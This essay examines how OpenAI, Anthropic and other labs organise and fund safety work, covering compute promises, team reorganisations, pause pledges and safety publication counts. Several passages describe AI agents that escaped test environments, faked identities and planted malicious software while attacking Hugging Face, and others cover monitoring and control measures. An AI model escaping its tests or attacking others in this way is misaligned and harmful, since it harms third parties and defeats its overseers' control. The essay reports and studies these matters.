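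The New Yorker also asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, meaning protection against threats to humanity's survival. An OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply is weaker evidence than the compute figure, because the representative may not have known the term, and OpenAI did have people working on alignment at the time.

### What the 20% meant

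The promise covered the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not the much larger supply it acquired later. One source told Kahn that, beyond that, nobody explained to the team how to calculate the 20%.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then. It might have owed the effort 20 units in each of the four years, or only a quarter of that, 5 units a year. On a third reading, it could provide 1 or 2 units a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. An executive who read the commitment this third way could have refused nearly every request before May 2024 and still believed that OpenAI was keeping its word.

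Waiting also made the promise easier to keep, because OpenAI's computing supply grew. By Epoch AI's estimates, the company had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. If the first figure is close to what OpenAI had secured in July 2023, the promised 20% was about 20,600, or 1.2% of the later supply. The promised amount could be larger, because "secured" may have included chips on order. But compute that arrives late may be much less useful, since in Gan's model safety research does the most good when it comes early, before the dangers it is meant to reduce.

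OpenAI and its critics also disagree about who was supposed to get the compute. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told a group of US senators that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not to a specific team, and that it was still honoring it. This surprised people who followed the company closely, because they had thought the compute was for the Superalignment team.

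The original announcement gives each side some support. In one passage, OpenAI introduced the new team and dedicated the compute to "this effort". In another, it dedicated the compute to solving the alignment of superintelligence, called the team its main bet in basic research, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. So OpenAI could fairly count relevant work done elsewhere in the company. Counting all safety work, as OpenAI seemed to do in its letter to the senators, is harder to justify. A filter that stops today's chatbot from giving out dangerous recipes is useful, but it doesn't address how to control a system smarter than its overseers.

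OpenAI may still keep the literal promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027. But the team it had created for the purpose got neither the compute nor a date for receiving it. There would be much less room for dispute if OpenAI had promised a specific amount each year, named the recipient and committed to publishing an account.

### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity, or both. OpenAI required departing employees to sign a separation agreement that barred them from criticizing the company. The agreement let OpenAI take back the equity of anyone who criticized the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. OpenAI told employees that they would also lose their equity if they refused to sign. It had used such terms since at least 2019.

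The news site Vox revealed the practice in May 2024, after the safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and shared some of the details. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing its paperwork. OpenAI later told current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had signed.

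The senators also asked whether OpenAI might punish critics by excluding them from tender offers, the private sales that let employees exchange their shares for cash. The company answered only that it had never canceled anyone's equity. That left much of the concern unaddressed, because shares are worth little to a person while they can't sell them.

The agreements make the early record hard to interpret. Before May 2024, a former employee might have said nothing because they had no complaints, or because complaining could have cost them a large sum. Later testimony may have the opposite bias, because people who left angry have more reason to talk to reporters than people who left satisfied.

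Restrictions on publication may have hidden still more. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that researchers who wanted to publish on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, faced a "chilling effect". He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish.

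### From Superalignment to Preparedness

OpenAI reorganized its safety staff repeatedly over the next two years. The table covers the four teams that figure most often in the debate.

| Team | Purpose | What OpenAI did | Members at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling superintelligence | Created it in July 2023, disbanded it in May 2024 | About 25 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI | Disbanded it in October 2024 | Not public |
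| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | Created it in September 2024, disbanded it by February 2026 | 7 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | Created it in 2023, disbanded it in July 2026 according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI denies | Not public |

The AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after six years at OpenAI. He wanted more freedom to publish, and wrote that it was reasonable for a company to set some limits but that OpenAI's had become too much. He told colleagues where the team's members would go but not why it was being disbanded. Its economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, its other members joined various teams, and Mission Alignment took over some of its projects.

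Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. But he also encouraged colleagues to stay and speak up, and told them that people usually overestimate the personal risk of raising a concern. He was much less hostile to OpenAI than Leike had been five months earlier.

The Mission Alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Altman announced on September 25, 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist. The team was small and its purpose was general, so closing it probably had little direct effect on technical safety research. Critics can still reasonably see the closure as a sign of the company's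 priorities.

In July 2026, OpenAI made a much larger change by putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese, then vice president of research and head of alignment. Her title became vice president of research and safety. Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after the reorganization. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Achiam also left that week. In a memo to staff, chief research officer Mark Chen said OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

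Preparedness had already changed leaders several times. Aleksander Mądry, who set it up, moved to another research role in July 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to health care applications in 2025. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he held the job for about five months.

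The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologized for repeating the story and said the only change was that Scandinaro had left the top post. But the Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that nobody disputed that the work had been divided by subject.

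The argument is therefore partly about the word "disbanded". On both accounts, the work continued and Preparedness no longer had its own head. It is unclear whether its members still worked as one team. If they did, the change was modest, but it was more significant if they reported to separate leaders who had other duties.

### The case for merging, and the case against

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the changes would strengthen safety work. More advanced technology required more robust safeguards, he argued, and the reorganization would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Chen likewise wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Both arguments predated 2026. When Leike resigned, Altman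 and Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and that it would put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

After Superalignment closed, several AI safety experts outside OpenAI also told The Information that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create an us-versus-them dynamic. TNW noted that a separate team's warnings can also go unread while the engineers who could act on them work elsewhere. The Columbia board made a similar complaint about NASA's safety engineers.

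Merging also suits people who correct faulty rewards during training more than it suits evaluators, who may have to tell the developers that their model is too dangerous to release.

The strongest objections concern authority. Under the old arrangement, a named team was responsible for deciding whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold, and outsiders could hold it to account. TNW argued that the decision now belongs to people on the teams that ship the product. Dividing the work by subject may also mean that risks spanning several subjects are missed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked identities, coordinated over months and planted malicious software. A cybersecurity specialist might notice the software and a self-improvement specialist might notice the coordination, but someone would have to connect the two findings.

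In 2024, The Information raised a related concern that folding Superalignment into research seemed to give Altman more direct power. OpenAI had just created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, but Altman was one of the committee's four members. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety throughout the company. Zico Kolter chairs it, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, is joining. At least on paper, this lets safety staff take concerns to a body above the research managers.

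A merger also makes a lab harder to check from outside. A reporter could ask how much computing power Superalignment had received and compare the answer with the 20% OpenAI had promised. After a merger, the same managers run safety and capabilities work, many employees do some of each, and the company has wide discretion over what to call safety. This is a drawback of integration even if the integrated teams do better research.

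### What happened after the merger

The July merger happened at almost the same time as the Hugging Face incident, so it can hardly have caused the failures behind the incident. OpenAI's agents had been working together for months by then. Two employees had also emailed top executives months earlier to warn that the company wasn't doing enough about security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, reports that executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the incident acknowledges that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments.

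The emails weaken the case for merging. Closer integration helps when managers would act on a warning but hear it too late. Here, top executives had the warning months in advance and put the release schedule first. Moving the people who gave the warning elsewhere in the company would not have changed that unless it also gave them more power over the schedule.

OpenAI's response in August is the best evidence in the merger's favor. On August 7, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging dangerous abilities, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had concluded this about Astra only the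 night before. It paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the two-week training pause, which covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Safety and alignment research took priority while engineers moved work into more secure environments, the opposite of what had happened when Superalignment asked for chips. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

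The company also changed its rule for responding to alarms. When a monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue, as the Columbia board thought NASA should have done.

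This monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. The match with the 20% promised in 2023 is a coincidence. Monitoring would add 2% to OpenAI's total compute use if the monitored work made up 10% of that total, and 6% if it made up 30%. OpenAI may now use a larger share of its compute for this one safeguard than Superalignment ever received. But monitoring today's models does not replace research on how to control much stronger ones, so OpenAI could devote far more compute to safety and still give too little to the work it promised in 2023.

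The slowdown might also have happened without the merger. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, under the old structure, and Forlini reports that the policy committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. That rule may have caused the slowdown. The public embarrassment of the Hugging Face incident would also have given OpenAI good reason to be careful, however its teams were organized. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, though its announcement lists the incident as one of the two developments behind them.

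It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed the rule consistently. In July, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have reached the level that called for a pause. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI rated Sol one level lower, at "High". The company's own staff decide when a model has reached a threshold, so even a strict rule can be lenient in practice if they are slow to conclude that it applies.

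The commercial cost of the August slowdown also seems to have been limited. The slowdown delayed OpenAI's research, but product work continued. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model, and OpenAI released Astra the same month. The episode is good evidence that a safety concern can interrupt training at OpenAI for a few weeks, but it doesn't show whether safety staff could keep a profitable model off the market for a year.

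Brockman described a broader change in a September interview with Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, and that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". If so, the company has a commercial reason to pay for safety work that allows training to resume. That fits the supporters' prediction that a lab will do more safety work as its models improve. This reasoning applies best to monitoring and secure test environments, and much less to research whose results would not affect the next training run.

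In October, David Robinson, who says he led the writing of safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that fixing problems after they appear guarantees periodic failures, which grow as systems become more capable. The August slowdown partly counters his criticism, since OpenAI acted before Astra had caused a known disaster, though only weeks after other models had escaped.

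By November, OpenAI had also invited four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its alignment and monitoring from inside the company, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their findings may eventually be better evidence about the merged organization than the company's announcements or its critics' resignations.

### Possible causes

OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips, which looks like capabilities work crowding out safety work. Critics often treat OpenAI's history as showing that this happens when one company does both, but several other things happened at the same time as the shortage.

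One explanation is that Superalignment lost influence because of the board crisis, in which its leader, Sutskever, tried and failed to remove the chief executive. That could happen to a team of any kind. The sixth source's memory of trouble from the beginning counts against this explanation, as does Kokotajlo's statement that his concerns about the company's culture predated the crisis. But the crisis came only about four months after the promise, enough time for one or two quarterly budgets. That is too short to establish how OpenAI would have treated the team if Sutskever had kept his position.

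Brockman told Stratechery that the crisis came instead from interpersonal tensions that the company had failed to address, and that OpenAI had a good deal of "management debt" in those years. This account is obviously convenient for him, since he was on Altman's side, but poor management could also explain why OpenAI made a promise that nobody had worked out how to calculate.

Growth may also explain the refusals. OpenAI went from about 770 employees at the time of the crisis to 1,700 less than a year later, while demand for ChatGPT strained its supply of chips. Executives turn down requests from many teams in a shortage, so one would need to compare approval rates across teams to tell scarcity from low regard for safety. If executives approved, for example, 20% of flex requests from both safety and capabilities teams, the problem was mainly scarcity, but if they approved 10% from Superalignment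 and 70% from capabilities teams, they were putting safety last. Kahn's sources described only refusals of Superalignment's requests, and OpenAI has not published approval rates by team.

Turnover raises the same difficulty. About half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff left within a few months in 2024, which seems too many to be ordinary job changes. In 2026, though, safety leaders left alongside many others. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's second in command left within about a month, as the company prepared to go public. Heidecke's departure that summer is therefore weaker evidence of a conflict over safety than Leike's, particularly since Leike stated his reasons publicly.

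Altman and Brockman may also have changed their minds about which research was useful. If they believed that testing current models would teach them more than studying hypothetical ones, they could have cut Superalignment's compute without caring less about safety. That belief also favors research that helps a company release products, so even they might have found it hard to tell whether they held it for scientific or commercial reasons.

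Even if OpenAI broke its promise to the Superalignment team, the team may have had more compute than it would have found almost anywhere outside a frontier lab. If it received 1–2% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2023, it had the equivalent of about 1,000 to 2,000 H100s, or 40 to 80 for each member. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the same compute would have cost an independent institute roughly $18 million to $35 million a year, which few universities could have afforded for 25 people.

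## Safety work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs

OpenAI's history doesn't show whether Superalignment ran short of chips because the company did both safety and capabilities work, or because of problems specific to OpenAI, such as its board crisis. Other labs with different leaders and founding aims also do both. Anthropic is the most useful comparison because its founders left OpenAI to start a company devoted to safety. If a mission can protect safety work from a growing business, it should have done so there.

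### Where labs put their safety staff

Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees. Jan Leike joined later, after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic has several teams working on safety, according to its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. Its alignment staff help train each model.

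Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling models that may be dangerous. In 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post. Colleagues can't easily ignore someone that senior, but the person who judges the risks is then also involved in the research that creates them. The board that investigated the Columbia space shuttle accident objected to a similar overlap at NASA.

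Google DeepMind set up a safety and alignment organization under Anca Dragan in early 2024. Dragan co-wrote the October 2026 account of the accidental training penalty, which suggests that safety staff there can see what happens in training runs. The lab has also described a council on AGI safety led by co-founder Shane Legg, but the Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At OpenAI, company leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety.

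Meta lists a single team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment within Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its models, as well as a team for AI security. People who train a Meta model to behave well may therefore work beside those who try to break it. This should help them share findings quickly, but Shah and colleagues advised keeping the red team separate from the developers of the protections. Meta employees can report violations of the company's safety rules, anonymously if they wish, to its Chief AI Officer, among others. Meta created that post in 2025 and gave it to Alexandr Wang, who also ran the division building the models. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written protections for employees who report violations reasonable, but says the company has undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

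xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the extreme case. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. xAI's risk rules, last updated in August 2025, set numerical thresholds for a few dangers, but no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. xAI has its own frontier models, chips and engineers, so it could do safety research as cheaply as its rivals. Its record counts against the supporters' expectation that companies will do more safety work because it is cheap for them.

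In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to remove commercial pressure altogether. They promised that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence. Under this plan, a safety team doesn't compete with customers for chips, but it still competes with capabilities research, which the founders intended to advance as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Serving paying customers takes only a minority of Anthropic's compute spending, so a similar plan there would leave capabilities research as the larger competitor for chips. By November 2025, Sutskever was publicly saying that there were good reasons to release AI gradually instead. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Safe Superintelligence, and outsiders have little else to judge its plan by.

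### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of stronger models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026.

The new policy adds more disclosure: Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and has promised a risk report every three to six months. It must bring in at least one outside reviewer when a report both covers a model past the policy's threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The company also shares the complete reports with many of its employees. Some stricter controls, such as enforcing usage rules against everyone up to the chief executive, appear only as recommendations for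 the whole industry. These changes should make Anthropic easier to check, but a critical review doesn't oblige it to stop.

Anthropic can now give heavy weight to comparisons with competitors when it decides whether to go ahead. Suppose it estimates that releasing a model carries a 2% chance of disaster. A fixed limit of 1% would stop the release. But if a rival's similar model carries a 3% chance, Anthropic can argue that the world is safer when customers use its model instead. If five labs reason this way and each release one model with an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10%, even though every lab can truthfully say that it is no more dangerous than the others.

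Anthropic's general argument for working at the frontier supports the change, because a careful lab that stops alone loses influence while the others continue. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026, both competition and Anthropic's revenue had grown a great deal, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed to the change.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or voided pledges to pause. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework allowed for pausing development, but versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. In April 2026 Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest danger threshold with one to develop the model with protections in place. Four labs with different missions, owners and team structures made similar changes, so competition is a more likely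 cause than how they organize their safety staff.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. Each endorsement depends on several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that each can verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and their proposals don't define what would start or end a pause.

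A written pledge is an imperfect guide to what a lab will do. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, even though it had already weakened its pledge. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in spring 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It didn't release Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public until June. That delay is some of the better evidence that safety concerns can hold back a valuable product at Anthropic.

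### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. The company described its unusual ownership in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed two days before the offering. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally.

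This arrangement makes it hard for outside shareholders to force cuts in safety work. It offers less protection if the founders themselves decide that the company has to move faster, and Mowshowitz reads the October version of the prospectus as saying roughly that. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

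The tone of a prospectus is weak evidence of a company's priorities, since lawyers help write it for investors. The business plan is better evidence, because a company can get into legal trouble for misdescribing its plans to investors. Anthropic's plan commits the company to a kind of progress that its own safety staff consider dangerous, though the plan doesn't necessarily displace safety research, which may also speed up as models improve.

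Anthropic also tells investors that its views on safety could cost them money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The warning has some basis, because before the offering Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal suggests that the company will give up some revenue for its principles, although it may also have helped Anthropic's reputation with other customers and with recruits. Because the dispute was about how customers use a model, it reveals little about the budget for safety research.

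### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On November 18, the day before the offering, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement against Anthropic. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with its attempt to build self-improving AI. The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. By November 24, the statement had more than 1,000 signers.

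*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's three charges against Anthropic: it warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The February change is documented, and Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the charge about self-improvement. The lobbying charge is harder to judge, because a company can oppose a bill either because it is strict or because it is badly written.

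*The MisAnthropic Statement* begins by accusing Anthropic's rivals of racing toward superintelligence too. Its specific complaint is that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. A person could sign it and still believe that Anthropic is safer than its competitors. The signers seem to have had different reasons for signing. They included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The list is good evidence of wide distrust, but people who disagree this much probably don't share a view of how Anthropic should divide its chips between safety and capabilities work.

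Amodei had answered a similar challenge the month before from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation. Calvin was unhappy about draft legislation that Anthropic had privately circulated to lawmakers, and asked on X why anyone should trust the company. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise the standard for everyone else by building AI responsibly at the frontier.

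If that strategy works, other labs would be expected to copy Anthropic's safety practices, and to some extent they did. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024. But labs can also copy each other in weakening their policies. Google DeepMind removed its language about holding development before Anthropic dropped its pause commitments, and Meta weakened its rules two months after Anthropic did. Whether or not any of them was following another, Anthropic's example didn't prevent these changes.

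Soares also criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than others, but he argues that a company that does so has a duty to do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, endorsing a joint pause is a start, but a company that believed its own warnings would campaign much harder for one.

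### What labs publish on safety

A lab's statements and policies describe what it intends to do, while its papers record the work it has done and chosen to publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, then searched a public archive for papers with relevant terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the three labs. They assigned each paper to the category that fit it best.

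| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Safety among many interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
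| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Safety by design means building AI in a new way that gives strong theoretical reasons to expect safety, for instance with mathematical proofs. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned in order to study misalignment. Control means limiting the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker, trusted model check its code.

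Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern with three incentives. Research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Work on human feedback does all three, because it produces chatbots that give more helpful answers and fewer offensive ones. Research on model organisms brings almost none of these benefits. News that a company has built a deceptive AI could alarm the public and encourage new regulation. If the research reveals a danger that later harms someone, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent. The models are also usually too simple to help improve products.

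The other neglected topics have their own difficulties. When several companies' AI systems interact badly, it may be unclear which company is at fault, so each has less reason to prevent the problem. Safety by design could take many years, and the resulting systems might at first be less capable. Control was a new idea in 2024, with only one paper under that name anywhere. A company also might not want to advertise a method that assumes its models have bad intentions.

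This account fits the earlier point about the safety tax, that a profit-seeking lab has least reason to fund work that doesn't improve its products. But Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of founders and employees out of their analysis. Interpretability was the second most common topic even though its commercial benefits are indirect, which suggests that values matter too. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, about two-thirds of the total, which Delaney and colleagues give as 17 in one place and 19 in another. They suggest that this share may reflect Anthropic's particular history and values more than corporate incentives in general.

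Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to do more research on control and honesty, and to keep neglecting model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design. These predictions can now be partly tested. According to the Future of Life Institute, by 2026 OpenAI listed oversight and control among its safety projects, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic were mentoring outsiders in control and in model organisms. The prediction about control looks right, but the one about model organisms was probably too pessimistic. Delaney and colleagues had said, though, that Anthropic might continue that research, which it pioneered.

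The labs may have worked on topics for which the table shows zero. DeepMind, for instance, had a team studying how AI systems interact, but the search missed some relevant papers because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right words. Labs may also keep robustness research private, since publishing a defense can help attackers get around it.

### Safety as a share of all publications

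*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Lennart Finke, 2026) measures safety's share of three labs' published work, since a lab could publish many safety papers and still focus mostly on other things. Finke collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He then classified each item as safety work or not, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share changed over time.

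The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell substantially at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its work around 2023.

One reader pointed out that the count had missed an Anthropic website. Many of the company's alignment posts appear only there, including research on whether models hide their reasoning and a joint evaluation with OpenAI. Several of these posts date from 2025, so leaving them out could explain much of the apparent decline in the share of posts about safety. Suppose Anthropic's main site had 10 posts in 2023, 7 of them on safety, and 30 posts in 2025, 12 of them on safety. The share would fall from 70% to 40%. But if the second site also had 15 safety posts in 2025, the true share would be 27 of 45, or 60%.

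Safety's share of a lab's publications also depends on what the lab chooses to publish. Labs seldom publish research that makes their best language models more capable, because competitors could use it, but they are freer to publish safety work and applications to science. For example, two labs might each complete 20 safety studies and 80 other studies in a year, and publish all their safety work. If one publishes 10 of its other studies and the other publishes 60, safety will make up 67% of the first lab's publications and 25% of the second's, even though it was 20% of the studies at both. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with language models, so safety's share of its publications is likely to look low next to that of other labs.

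Finke acknowledged that a blog post and a paper are not equivalent, and that OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for its blog posts. Titles also don't show how many people did the work. The fall at Anthropic might be real, since the company released far more products in 2025 than in 2023, but this evidence doesn't show whether its research changed or only what it announces and where.

### Grades, papers and staff numbers

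For the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded companies in six areas, using public documents, companies' survey answers and other evidence available by June 3. The institute averaged their grades. It also counted technical papers relevant to extreme risks, building on a list by Zach Stein-Perlman of the website AI Lab Watch. In the table below, "existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

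| Company | Overall grade | Governance | Existential safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | D | 40 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | 4 |
| xAI | F | F | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0 |

Anthropic also came first in five of the six areas. Favoritism probably doesn't explain this, since the institute's founder and chair, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement against the company. But the experts could grade only what they could see, so a lab that publishes a lot gives them more to reward. Each expert also chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the gap between OpenAI's average of 2.28 and Google DeepMind's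 2.01 exceeds ordinary disagreement among graders.

Staff numbers would measure effort more directly, and the survey asked for the name, purpose and approximate technical headcount of every team focused mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a headcount, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as resisting attempts to get around a model's rules, and Z.ai has no papers in the count of research on extreme risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts. The size of OpenAI's Superalignment team became public only after the company had closed it.

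Even complete headcounts would need careful interpretation, because companies may label the same job differently and AI agents now do part of the research.

### Comparing the labs

The data are good enough to separate labs that do substantial safety research from labs that do very little. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have several safety teams, dozens of relevant papers and detailed safety frameworks. The institute found no meaningful safety team and no relevant papers at xAI. The gap is large and appears in every measure, so differences in how companies publish are unlikely to explain it.

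Comparisons among the three leading labs are much less reliable. Anthropic published the most papers on extreme risks, but its lead over Google DeepMind is small (46 to 40), and a different search could reverse it. Outsiders cannot convert these counts into papers per researcher or per chip. Anthropic has estimated the share of its research compute that goes to safety, but the other two labs have not published comparable estimates, so the three cannot be ranked on this measure.

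Trends within one company are somewhat more reliable than comparisons between companies, if the counting rules stay the same and the company doesn't change where it publishes. By the institute's count, Anthropic published 7 relevant papers in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. It published 8 in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 19 a year. Google DeepMind's total fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, and it published 7 in the first five months of 2026. OpenAI published 2 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, then 5 by the end of May 2026. A few more or fewer papers would change the trend for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, but the growth at Anthropic is probably real.

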